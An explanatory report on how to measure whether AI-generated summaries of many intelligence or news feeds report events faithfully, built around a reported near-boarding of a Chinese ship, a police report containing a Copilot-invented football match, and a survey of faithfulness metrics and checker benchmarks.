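# Measuring whether AI summaries of many intelligence feeds report events faithfully

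## What fusion systems do and how one went wrong

A fusion system is software that combines reports from many feeds into one written account of what happened. A feed is a continuing stream of reports from one channel, such as a news wire, a sensor log or social media posts. For decades analysts did this work by hand. They read the incoming reports, worked out which ones were about the same event, and wrote a page or two for someone with no time to read the originals. Newer systems give much of this work to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and that can translate, summarise and answer questions.

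Because a language model works by predicting likely words, it can write a fluent sentence about an event that no feed reported. Researchers call this hallucination. Readers of a fused account will have trouble noticing it, because the invented sentence looks like all the others and the account is meant to save them from reading the feeds. Researchers therefore want to measure faithfulness, which means agreement between a summary and its sources, whether or not the sources are true.

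### The false report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a false intelligence report circulated within the US military. It placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in an exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

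According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* on the shipping news site gCaptain, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. That intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to ynet's *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026). The chatbot combined open-source (publicly available) information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This second step added no evidence, but Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis pass for a conventional intelligence product.

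Commanders began to prepare an interception. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story, in which two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third person said that military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked harder at the report only shortly before the operation, and found the chatbot's mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship sailed on.

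All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name, and the other outlets retell CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and a Defense Department official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose account The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the cargo really was. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official quoted by Ornedo thought the difference was small because the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones.

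It is also hard to learn about faithfulness from this case because the inputs are secret. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, or it may have faithfully passed on an intercept that was itself mistaken or ambiguous. CNN's report that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material fits either explanation, while The Maritime Executive's report that it made up its conclusion fits only the first. The case involved one analyst's query, so it doesn't test a system that reads dozens of feeds, and it can't give a failure rate without a count of the queries that went well. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but no count is public.

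### Who uses them

Many people could use the analyst's method. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the American military's use of AI. Schuler writes that it covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and includes an effort to turn intelligence into military capability faster. A memo announcing the strategy promised leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff at every level of classification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Adoption is decentralised, with different organisations running different systems under different safety procedures, and Schuler reports no single standard for verifying their output.

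Like fusion systems, targeting software depends on intelligence from many places, but it produces a list of coordinates instead of prose. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that within a day of the Iran campaign's start, such software had produced hundreds of coordinates for strikes. A missile strike in late February hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. AI's role is disputed, and the sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blame people. On either account, someone had the right information and it did not reach those who acted. Better fusion is supposed to prevent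 that, so the ship case alone is a poor argument for going without it.

Private companies and armed groups' backers can do similar work from public data. The Chinese firm MizarVision advertises that it located American weapons in the Middle East before the war and exposed how carrier groups refuelled. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the firm analyses data including satellite images and the position signals of aircraft and ships, but does not disclose where it gets them. American officials responded to such disclosures by asking for satellite imagery to stop being distributed, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an incident monitor entry whose text is AI-generated. Schuler reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted an Iran-linked user who had built a pipeline with Claude's help to track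 US naval positions.

By 2024, the vendor Rhombus Power was describing a system with more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages (Fortune, 2024). One open question for police work is where the model should run. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, cites the argument that police forces should run downloadable models on their own machines, because with a commercial cloud service every query and finding passes through another company's computers.

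### From feeds to a finished account

Palmieri and colleagues divide open-source intelligence into collection, processing, analysis, verification, reporting and dissemination. A fusion system built on a language model goes through similar stages. Dividing its work into seven steps is useful because each step can introduce a different kind of error into the account.

**Collecting.** The software pulls in new items from every feed. When a feed fails or falls behind, the lack of new items can be mistaken for a lack of events. Old data can also be mistaken for current data. In the school case, Air Force Times recounts, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had based its coordinates on outdated intelligence that did not show the school. An adversary may also plant false items. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agentic systems, in which the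 model chooses its own tools and steps, only under benign conditions.

Translation can introduce errors because every language has words with more than one meaning. In English, "strike" can mean a missile attack or a walkout by dockworkers. Names can also cause errors. If a town's name has three spellings in the Latin alphabet, the software can treat it as three towns, and the mistake appears only later, when the software tries to match reports.

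**Extracting claims.** The model breaks each report into short statements of who did what, where and when. It can easily lose small words that change the meaning. If it drops the denial from "Police denied that a bomb went off at the station", it records a bombing that the source didn't report. It can also get the date wrong when a report says "yesterday" and a site reposts it two days later.

**Matching.** The system must next decide which statements concern the same event. It can wrongly join two incidents into one or split one into two. The chances for error grow quickly with the number of reports, because *n* reports form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Software that compared all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 reports and wrongly linked one in a thousand would make about 500 false links.

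Fusion software has to reconcile conflicting reports, such as when one feed reports three dead and another reports eleven. It can use the newest figure, the most frequent one or the one from the most trusted feed, or it can give both. Using the most frequent figure is risky because ten outlets may all have copied it from the same place. If the summary gives only the chosen figure, the reader does not learn that the feeds disagreed.

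**Writing.** The model now composes the account, and it can add an event that has no source or state a rumour as fact. A retelling of the ship story shows how a small change in wording can alter the facts. CNN reported that officials dug into a report by a special operations analyst and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. The Jerusalem Post's version uses almost all the same words but says the analyst made the discovery, which credits the person who made the error with catching it. The same article attributes the detail about the aircraft to "the two other sources", while CNN attributed it to one of the first two sources and another person, so the total rises from three sources to four. The article has a reporter's byline, and people make these mistakes too. A check that only counted shared words would probably miss both errors.

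**Reviewing.** Finally, a person or a second model compares the draft with the sources. Review fails when the reviewer lacks time or access to the sources, or takes a tidy format as a sign that somebody else has already checked the draft. In the ship case, review led officials to stop the operation, but only after the report had circulated and the aircraft had taken off.

Small error rates compound along such a chain. Suppose each of the six steps before review handles an item correctly 98 times in 100, and errors at different steps are independent. Then about 89% of items (0.98⁶) reach review without error. If each step is right 95 times in 100, the share falls to about 74%. These rates are invented, and real errors are probably not independent. A garbled place name makes a false match more likely, while a contradiction at the reconciling step can expose an earlier error.

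### Precision, recall and machine graders

Almost every attempt to score such a system uses precision and recall. Precision is the share of what the system reported that is correct, and recall is the share of what it should have reported that it actually reported.

Suppose the feeds contain ten events one day (the numbers are again invented) and the account lists eight, six of which match events in the feeds. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Two entries match no event in the feeds, and four events are missing from the account. Either figure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A system that listed only the two events it was surest of, both correct, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. One that listed every candidate, however doubtful, would raise recall but add many false alarms. The ship report was an error of precision and the missed note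 about the school was one of recall, which is a reason not to tune a system for one figure alone.

Both figures need a reference list of the events that belong in the account. Scoring against a list drawn from the feeds measures faithfulness, while scoring against a list of what really happened measures factual truth, and the same account can do well on one and badly on the other. A list of what really happened seldom exists during a crisis.

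Someone must also decide whether each entry matches. With thousands of data streams, people cannot do this for every account, so developers use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's output. The judge typically receives a sentence from the summary and the source passages, then returns a verdict such as "supported" or "unsupported". The judge also makes mistakes, which can be measured with the same precision and recall. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are unsupported, and the judge flags 12 sentences, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12, about 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. It misses two unsupported sentences and wrongly flags four supported ones. Calculating these figures requires a sample of sentences that people have graded by hand.

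Few published studies measure whole systems. Palmieri and colleagues found that more than twenty of the 74 studies they surveyed name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it end to end on an open-source intelligence system. That system, which fetches relevant documents before the model answers, had a hallucination rate of 4%, under conditions they describe as favourable and impossible to reproduce. The research deals mostly with collection and analysis, and much less with verification and reporting, the stages where the ship report went wrong and where officials eventually caught the error.

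How capable a model looks can also depend on the test. In one study in the survey, the model GPT-4o answered 91.25% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72.24% for human experts. Another study gave models the actual work of a threat analyst, which is much closer to a fusion system's job. They had to sort a stream of unstructured reports, search further and draft an assessment. None of them reached a standard that analysts would accept on report quality or on describing complex attackers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones would surely do better on both tests.

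## What counts as an event and what counts as reporting it faithfully

Before calculating precision or recall, an evaluator must decide what counts as one event and when an entry in the summary matches an event in the feeds. Both decisions are debatable. A warehouse blast and the fire that follows could be one event or two, and an entry with the right warehouse but the wrong number of injured could be a match or a miss.

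### The event record

An event is a reported happening, identified by its type, participants, place and time. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) similarly defines an event as "an occurrence or action reported in news articles". Both definitions include events that were reported but did not happen.

To compare a summary with its feeds, an evaluator can write down each report as an event record. The record lists the event's type, participants, place and time, as well as who the source is, whether the source affirms or denies the event, and how certain the source is. The last three fields describe the reporting, so a single event can have several records that contradict one another. The record also needs each participant's role, because "fans attacked a driver" and "a driver attacked fans" have the same type and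 participants but swap the attacker and the victim.

Researchers don't always keep the extra fields. Lei and Huang wanted to produce politically neutral summaries from sets of three news articles, one each from a liberal, a centrist and a conservative outlet. Their software picks out the words that signal events, then records whether two mentions within an article refer to the same event, which event came first, whether one caused the other, and whether one is part of the other. Another program finds mentions of the same event across articles, and a language model uses the resulting graph to write the summary. Each event in the graph can have a moral label, such as "care" or "harm", because journalists often convey a political stance through moral judgement. The graph has no field for denial, certainty or source. That suits Lei and Huang's purpose, but it would be a serious gap in a fusion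 system, where an attack that police confirmed and one that a ministry denied could look the same.

Their relations do help with the warehouse case. If the blast set off the fire, an evaluator can record two events with a causal link or treat both as parts of one larger incident. Either choice works if the evaluator makes it before scoring and applies it to both the feeds and the summary.

### The Karsa example

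Everything in this example is invented, including the port city of Karsa. Six items reach a fusion system on the same day.

| Item | What it reports | Place | Affirmed or denied | Certainty | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A blast | North Depot | Affirmed | Stated as fact | Police log |
| B | A fire, cause unknown | A depot | Affirmed | Fire stated as fact, cause left open | Local news |
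| C | The same fire, with "drone?" added | A depot | Fire affirmed, drone neither | Drone only a question | Social media post repeating B |
| D | "Possible drone strike" | Not given | Affirmed | Possible | Wire service, citing local media |
| E | A separate fire, three people injured | South Dock | Affirmed | Stated as fact | Hospital |
| F | Any attack | Not given | Denied | Firm | Ministry |

The system writes: "A drone strike on a Karsa depot injured three people, multiple sources confirm."

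That sentence contains four errors, though nearly every word has some basis in the feeds, which would make it easy to believe. One error is certainty inflation: it states the drone strike as fact, when the post was only a question about a drone and the wire service called a strike possible. Another is a merged event: it moves the three people injured in the South Dock fire to the depot, even though the hospital described that fire as separate.

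The phrase "multiple sources confirm" loses attribution, because the reader can no longer tell who said what. Only items C and D mention a drone, and neither confirms one. They may not be independent, since the post repeats local news and the wire service cites local media. The system also omitted the ministry's denial of an attack. The ministry may have reasons to hide one, but a commander deciding how to respond would want to know about the denial.

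A faithful version is longer: "Police logged a blast at Karsa's North Depot, and local news reported a depot fire of unknown cause. A wire service citing local media raised a possible drone strike, and a ministry denied any attack. A hospital reported three people injured in a separate fire at South Dock." It leaves open whether the blast and the depot fire were the same incident, because item B does not name the depot.

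Other summaries of the same six items could go wrong in four further ways. A statement that rescue boats had searched the harbour would be a fabricated event, because no item reports a search and the items together do not imply one. If the blast and the depot fire were one incident, listing them as two would split an event. Giving five injured at South Dock instead of three would be a wrong detail. If the hospital later corrected its figure to two, a summary that evening that still gave three would be outdated. Outdated statements are hard to catch because a checker that looks for any supporting source will find one. The checker also has to know when each item arrived and whether a later one replaced it.

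The type of an error depends on both the feeds and the summary. The drone strike in the Karsa sentence is not a fabricated event, because items C and D raise the possibility. Without those items, the same words would be a fabrication. A developer who sees only the summary therefore cannot tell whether to repair the writing step or the matching step.

### Faithful but false, and other hard cases

Suppose the hospital miscounted and four people were hurt at South Dock. The sentence "A hospital reported three people injured" is faithful and also true, because the hospital did report that. "Three people were injured" agrees with the source but is false. Keeping the attribution therefore protects the reader from some of the sources' mistakes but does not correct them.

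Conversely, an unsupported statement can turn out to be true. If investigators later proved that a drone had hit the depot, the Karsa sentence would be right about the strike but still unfaithful, because on the day nobody had confirmed one. Giving credit for it would reward an unsupported claim, and the system would make such claims on other days too. This is a reason to score faithfulness and factual truth separately. A low faithfulness score means the system needs work, while a faithful account that proves false indicates a problem in the feeds.

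A statement can also be faithful even if no single source supports it. Suppose a seventh invented item, a land register, lists North Depot as railway property. The register and the police log together imply that a blast hit a railway depot, though neither does alone. A checker that compares each sentence with one source at a time would wrongly flag that statement.

The test for such cases is entailment, which means that the new statement must be true if all the sources are right. If the police log and the register are right, a blast hit a railway depot, so that statement passes. The claim that a drone caused the blast fails, because the police could be right about the blast and the wire service right that a strike was possible, even if the cause was a gas leak.

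This test fails in its simple form when sources contradict each other. If one feed reports three dead and another eleven, they cannot both be right about the same event at the same moment, so there is no situation where both are true in which to check the new statement. In formal logic, a contradiction entails every statement. Testing the summary against the fact that each source made its report avoids this problem. "One feed reported three dead and another eleven" then passes, and "Eleven people died" fails.

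Intelligence readers often want more than what the sources strictly imply. A summary could include a judgement, labelled as such, that the reports are consistent with a drone strike but that none confirms it. An evaluator should not count a judgement labelled this way as a reported event. A faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the judgement is good.

### Counting events

With these definitions an evaluator can apply precision and recall to events:

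Event precision = faithfully reported events in the summary ÷ all events in the summary

Event recall = source events that appear in the summary ÷ source events that should appear

Suppose an evaluator decides that a summary of the Karsa items should contain three events: the depot incident, the disputed drone strike and the fire at South Dock. The system's sentence presents one event with four errors. These count together as one unfaithful event, so event precision is 0/1. Recall is 0/3 if only faithful mentions count, but 2/3 if any mention counts, because the sentence mentions the depot incident and the drone strike. The longer, faithful version scores 3/3 on both precision and recall.

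A cruder method that compares only event types would give the bad sentence a precision of 2/2, because it would match the strike and the injury in the summary to the possible strike and the injury in the feeds.

That weakness matters when reading published results. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) compares the events in news summaries with those in the original articles. Precision for event types was always above 90%, meaning that summaries rarely mentioned a type of event that the article did not contain. This is good evidence that summaries of single articles don't invent events wholesale, but it is little evidence that a system reading many feeds will link injured people to the right fire. The paper also scores the roles and details attached to each event, which is closer to what a fusion system needs.

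Recall in that work was much lower than precision, partly by design, because each summary was compared with the events in the whole article, and a summary is supposed to leave most of them out. This is why the definition of event recall includes the words "that should appear". Somebody has to decide which events matter to the reader, and two commanders with different jobs could reasonably want different lists.

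The program that finds the events can also affect the result. Normistral-11b-warm ranked first among the summarising models when software detected the events in the articles, but Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked first when people marked them. A buyer comparing two fusion systems could therefore choose a different one depending on which program extracts the events.

*EventSum* (2024) is a dataset of Chinese news events, each covered by many articles, with a list of key elements that each summary should include. It uses models trained to judge entailment to check whether a summary contains each element. On a sample, event recall was 19.2% when judged by these models and 24.2% when judged by people, and the two agreed 95% of the time. If 95% is the plain share of cases in which they agreed, the five-point gap accounts for all the disagreement, so the models missed about a fifth of the events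 that people found (5.0/24.2). The paper attributes the gap to the varied wording of model-written summaries and argues that it does not affect comparisons between systems. The gap would, however, affect a claim that a particular system had reached a required level of recall.

Completeness needs its own score, because a one-line summary reporting only the blast at North Depot would be faithful. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) measures how well systems select content and leaves faithfulness to future work. A system could score high in such a study and still make every error in the Karsa sentence.

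All these counts depend on people's judgement, which is less reliable than one might expect. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, asked people to check language models' summaries of short stories. Several annotators could agree that a summary was faithful and all miss an error that was obvious once pointed out. The researchers concluded that any single human checking procedure is likely to miss inconsistencies, and they recommend using several. Their annotators had only one short story to check each summary against. The Karsa sentence is harder to check, because an annotator must notice that the three injured people come from item E, which in a real system could be one report among thousands.

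### Eight errors in a police report

A police report from Birmingham contains many of the same errors, and people probably made most of them. On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa there without its travelling supporters. The local safety advisory group had decided on 16 October to give them no tickets, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The force based that recommendation partly on its account of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

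In a letter to the home secretary, the chief inspector of constabulary lists eight inaccurate statements in a written report that the force gave the safety advisory group for a meeting on 24 October (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). Cooke does not sort them by type, but the types developed for Karsa fit them well.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found | Type of error |
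|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in the UK on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place | Fabricated event |
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch police say they deployed 1,200, and gave the figure of 5,000 for a match in Paris | Wrong detail, probably from a merge |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | A "conflation of multiple sources", wrongly stated as fact | Merge and certainty inflation |
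| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Wrong detail |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Wrong detail |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single report of an assault on one driver | Wrong detail and certainty inflation |
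| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Wrong detail, with the roles reversed |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Wrong detail |

The list contains only errors, so it can't be used to calculate precision for the whole report, but it does show that a check on event types would catch little. Someone did go into the water in Amsterdam, someone did pull down a flag, and an officer was hurt. Only the West Ham match corresponds to no real event. The canal claim is arguably the worst of the eight because it turns a victim into one of the attackers, an error that can be detected only if the record includes each participant's role.

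The match is also the only error that Cooke traces to AI. One interviewee told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable had told both the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI, but then corrected himself. In a letter to the committee the day after Cooke's, Guildford (2026) dates the Copilot search to 5 September 2025. The force's intelligence manager emailed the result to the commander planning the operation, who put it in his plan. The manager repeated it at a senior planning meeting on 17 September.

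The false match had been in the force's own papers for about seven weeks by the time it reached the October report. An evaluator who compared the report with those papers would have found the match and passed the sentence as faithful. As in the ship case, a model's answer had come to look like a source. An evaluator has to trace such an answer back to what the model read, and count the event as fabricated if the model read nothing about it.

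The origin of the figure of 5,000 officers is less clear. According to the force's records, Dutch commanders had said about 2,000 officers were on duty, but the same commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. A police report giving 2,000 would have been faithful to the force's records but false if the Dutch commanders were right the second time. The force had used 2,000 in a letter of 10 October, two weeks before it wrote 5,000. Its chief constable later called the larger number a "professional assumption", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), so the link to Paris is likely but not certain. Nobody can establish what the Dutch commanders said at the original meeting, because it took place online without a recording and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

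Later evidence suggests that AI played a larger role. The committee saw confidential material indicating that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It also says that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. It does not make clear which claims these were, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which of Cooke's eight errors came from people and which from software.

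The safety group first decided to ban the fans eight days before it received the report containing the invented football match, and Cooke found that the police's oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the inaccuracies. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the match got the fans banned, but the inaccuracies could still have influenced the decision. The letter of 10 October already contained some of them, the match was in the force's planning papers, and Cooke thinks the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend. The IOPC, the watchdog investigating the officers' conduct, wrote in August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. That fits the order of events only if it refers to that day's meeting, when the group reconsidered the ban and it stayed in place.

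The less striking errors may also have mattered more than the match. The sentence about the match that Cooke quotes mentions no violence, whereas the committee reports that the force's assessment of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for the recommendation. Event precision weights all unfaithful events equally, so a developer who wants to know which errors could change a decision has to grade their seriousness separately.

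The police's omissions also mattered. They had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but the committee found that the evidence police gave to the safety group focused heavily on the risk from Maccabi's fans. Correcting all eight statements would not have fixed this failure of recall, which a reviewer could have found only by reading the intelligence the police had left out.

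The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). If the force had checked only the statements that came from AI, it would have caught one of the eight errors going by Cooke's account, and perhaps a few more going by the committee's.

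## Scores that compare a summary with its sources

Several kinds of software score a summary against its sources, including LLM judges. Most check sentences or short claims instead of whole events, and they nearly always measure only precision, not recall.

### Comparing sentences and answers

An entailment model is a program trained on pairs of sentences to estimate the probability that one entails the other. Early attempts to use such models on summaries did little better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor results to researchers giving whole documents to models that had been trained on single sentences. In one example, the last of three summary sentences has no support in the document, yet a model gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entails the whole summary.

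SummaC instead compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. In the same example, the document has four sentences and the summary has three, which gives twelve probabilities.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
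| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest probability in each column and averages them, which gives 0.67 here. The low figure in the last column also shows which sentence is at fault. Because one mistaken high value can let a bad sentence pass, Laban and colleagues trained another version that uses all the values in a column. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, five points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

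A perfect entailment model that compared the Karsa summaries with the six feed items, one item at a time, would give the bad sentence 0, because no item entails that a drone strike injured three people. But it would give the faithful version only about 0.33, because only the sentence about the hospital follows from a single item. The first sentence combines the police log with local news, and the second combines the wire service with the ministry.

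*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes a score that uses two programs. One writes up to 20 questions about the summary. The other answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average overlap between the paired answers. When asked who scored their first try of the season in a rugby match, the second program answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on one set of news summaries, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together. On another set, whose summaries reworded the articles more heavily, the correlation was only 0.17.

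The result depends heavily on which questions the program writes. "How many people were injured?" gets the answer "three" from both the Karsa sentence and the feeds. "Where were they injured?" gets "a depot" from the sentence and "South Dock" from the feeds, which shows that the sentence merged separate events.

### Splitting a summary into claims

A sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split each text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry a single piece of information, and check every claim separately. For a text *y*:

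*f*(*y*) = claims in *y* that the source supports ÷ all claims in *y*

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Refusals and omissions do not lower the score, so a model can raise it by writing less.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the text against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are now very old, but the method is still in use. Min and colleagues also used an automated version, which came within two percentage points of the human scores, to grade 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

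The formula rests on the assumptions that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Wikipedia biographies meet these conditions reasonably well, but the Karsa feeds meet none of them. People could argue over whether "possible drone strike" supports any part of "drone strike", the attack matters more than the name of the depot, the ministry contradicts the wire service, and the social media post repeats local news. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the same assumptions.

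The Karsa sentence was "A drone strike on a Karsa depot injured three people, multiple sources confirm." Someone could split it into three claims: a drone struck a depot in Karsa, the strike injured three people, and multiple sources confirm the strike. The feeds support none of them, so the score is 0/3, but a finer split gives a different score.

| Claim | Do the feeds support it? |
|---|---|
| Something happened at a Karsa depot | Yes (A, B) |
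| It was an attack | No |
| A drone was involved | No |
| Three people were injured | Yes (E) |
| The incident at the depot injured them | No |
| Multiple sources confirm a drone strike | No |

The score is now 2/6, or 33%. A very thorough splitter could add that Karsa has a depot, that people were injured, and that more than one source mentioned a depot. The sentence implies all three and the sources support them, so the score rises to 5/9, or 56%, without any change to the summary.

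The faithful version scores 100% no matter how finely the software splits it, so the method still ranks the two summaries correctly. But a figure such as 56% means little unless the reader knows how the software split the text, and a developer should compare two systems only with the same splitter. The table also shows how a merged event can go undetected. "Three people were injured" passes on its own, and only the claim that links the injuries to the depot fails. If the splitter leaves out that link, the method misses the error.

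### Small checkers and LLM judges

Checking claims one at a time takes many calls to a model. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that a single biography in Min and colleagues' test needed 130 to 205 checks, and it describes a small model built to do this work cheaply. Training the model required examples of claims that look supported but are not, and GPT-4 wrote them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together. It then wrote a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim, and another with one sentence missing, which usually doesn't. After training on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, a version with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

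MiniCheck returns a verdict without a reason. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give both a verdict and an explanation. Training rewarded the model for a correct verdict and, separately, for an explanation that led a weaker model to the correct verdict. Across 12 datasets, FaithLens scored 86.4 and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall for faithful and unfaithful claims. That difference is too small to matter, but checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

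An LLM judge needs no special training. In the simplest setup, a developer asks it to answer 1 if the source supports a summary sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and can use the probability the model assigns to the 1 as a measure of confidence. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave each judge the source and six summaries, one by a person and five by models. The judge rated every summary from 1 to 5 on faithfulness and three other qualities. The researchers hid who had written each summary and shuffled the order.

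They also left out each model's ratings of its own work. Without these self-ratings, the judges scored Claude Opus 4.6's summaries 0.49 points below the human ones on faithfulness, but the gap shrank to 0.26 when self-ratings were included. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, also found systematic bias when models graded their own summaries. A developer should therefore avoid grading an account with the model that wrote it.

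It is less clear whether a developer should split sentences before giving them to a checker. MiniCheck's developers found splitting unnecessary, and when Si and colleagues tried it on ten checkers, no average score changed by more than half a point. But both tests supplied one grounding document for each claim. With many feeds, splitting can help when a sentence combines facts from different items. The first sentence of the faithful Karsa summary fails if a checker compares the whole sentence with one item at a time, but passes once the software separates what the police logged from what local news reported.

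### How often checkers agree with people

The same checker can look good or nearly useless depending on the test. GPT-4o and MiniCheck appear in three of them.

| Test | What the checker had to read | GPT-4o | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claims paired with documents, 12 datasets | 76.1 (macro-F1) | 80.7 (macro-F1) |
| Wan and colleagues | Long documents and sets of documents, 8 datasets | 64.1% (balanced accuracy) | 63.3% (balanced accuracy) |
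| FaithBench | Short passages chosen for difficulty | 56.3% (balanced accuracy) | 55.0% (balanced accuracy) |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different measures and different versions of MiniCheck. The middle row, from *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to what a fusion system does.

The figures in the last row are low largely because Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose passages for *FaithBench* whose summaries had divided the popular detectors. When two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong, so low scores were almost guaranteed. They collected 660 summaries by ten models and had people, mostly experts in detecting hallucinations, label the errors. The best detector reached 58%, which means that detectors offer little help with difficult summaries, not that they fail on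 nearly half of all summaries.

Bao and colleagues also separated unwanted hallucinations from benign ones, which add information that is missing from the passage but supported by common knowledge or reasoning. About a fifth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had a benign hallucination but no worse fault. The added background could mislead readers of an intelligence summary, who would assume a feed had reported it, though ordinary readers might welcome it.

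People find this work hard too. Before discussing their labels, the FaithBench annotators sometimes agreed no more often than chance would predict. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found a more systematic problem with how human labels are interpreted. Most benchmarks give each summary one human label and assume that a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. If so, the label should follow the grade of the worst sentence. But when five LLM judges graded each sentence, the average grade often fitted the human labels better than the lowest. It did so for all five judges on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

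In one benchmark, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator rechecked a sample of 28 flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 contained real errors. A strict checker can therefore score lower on such a benchmark for catching errors that people missed.

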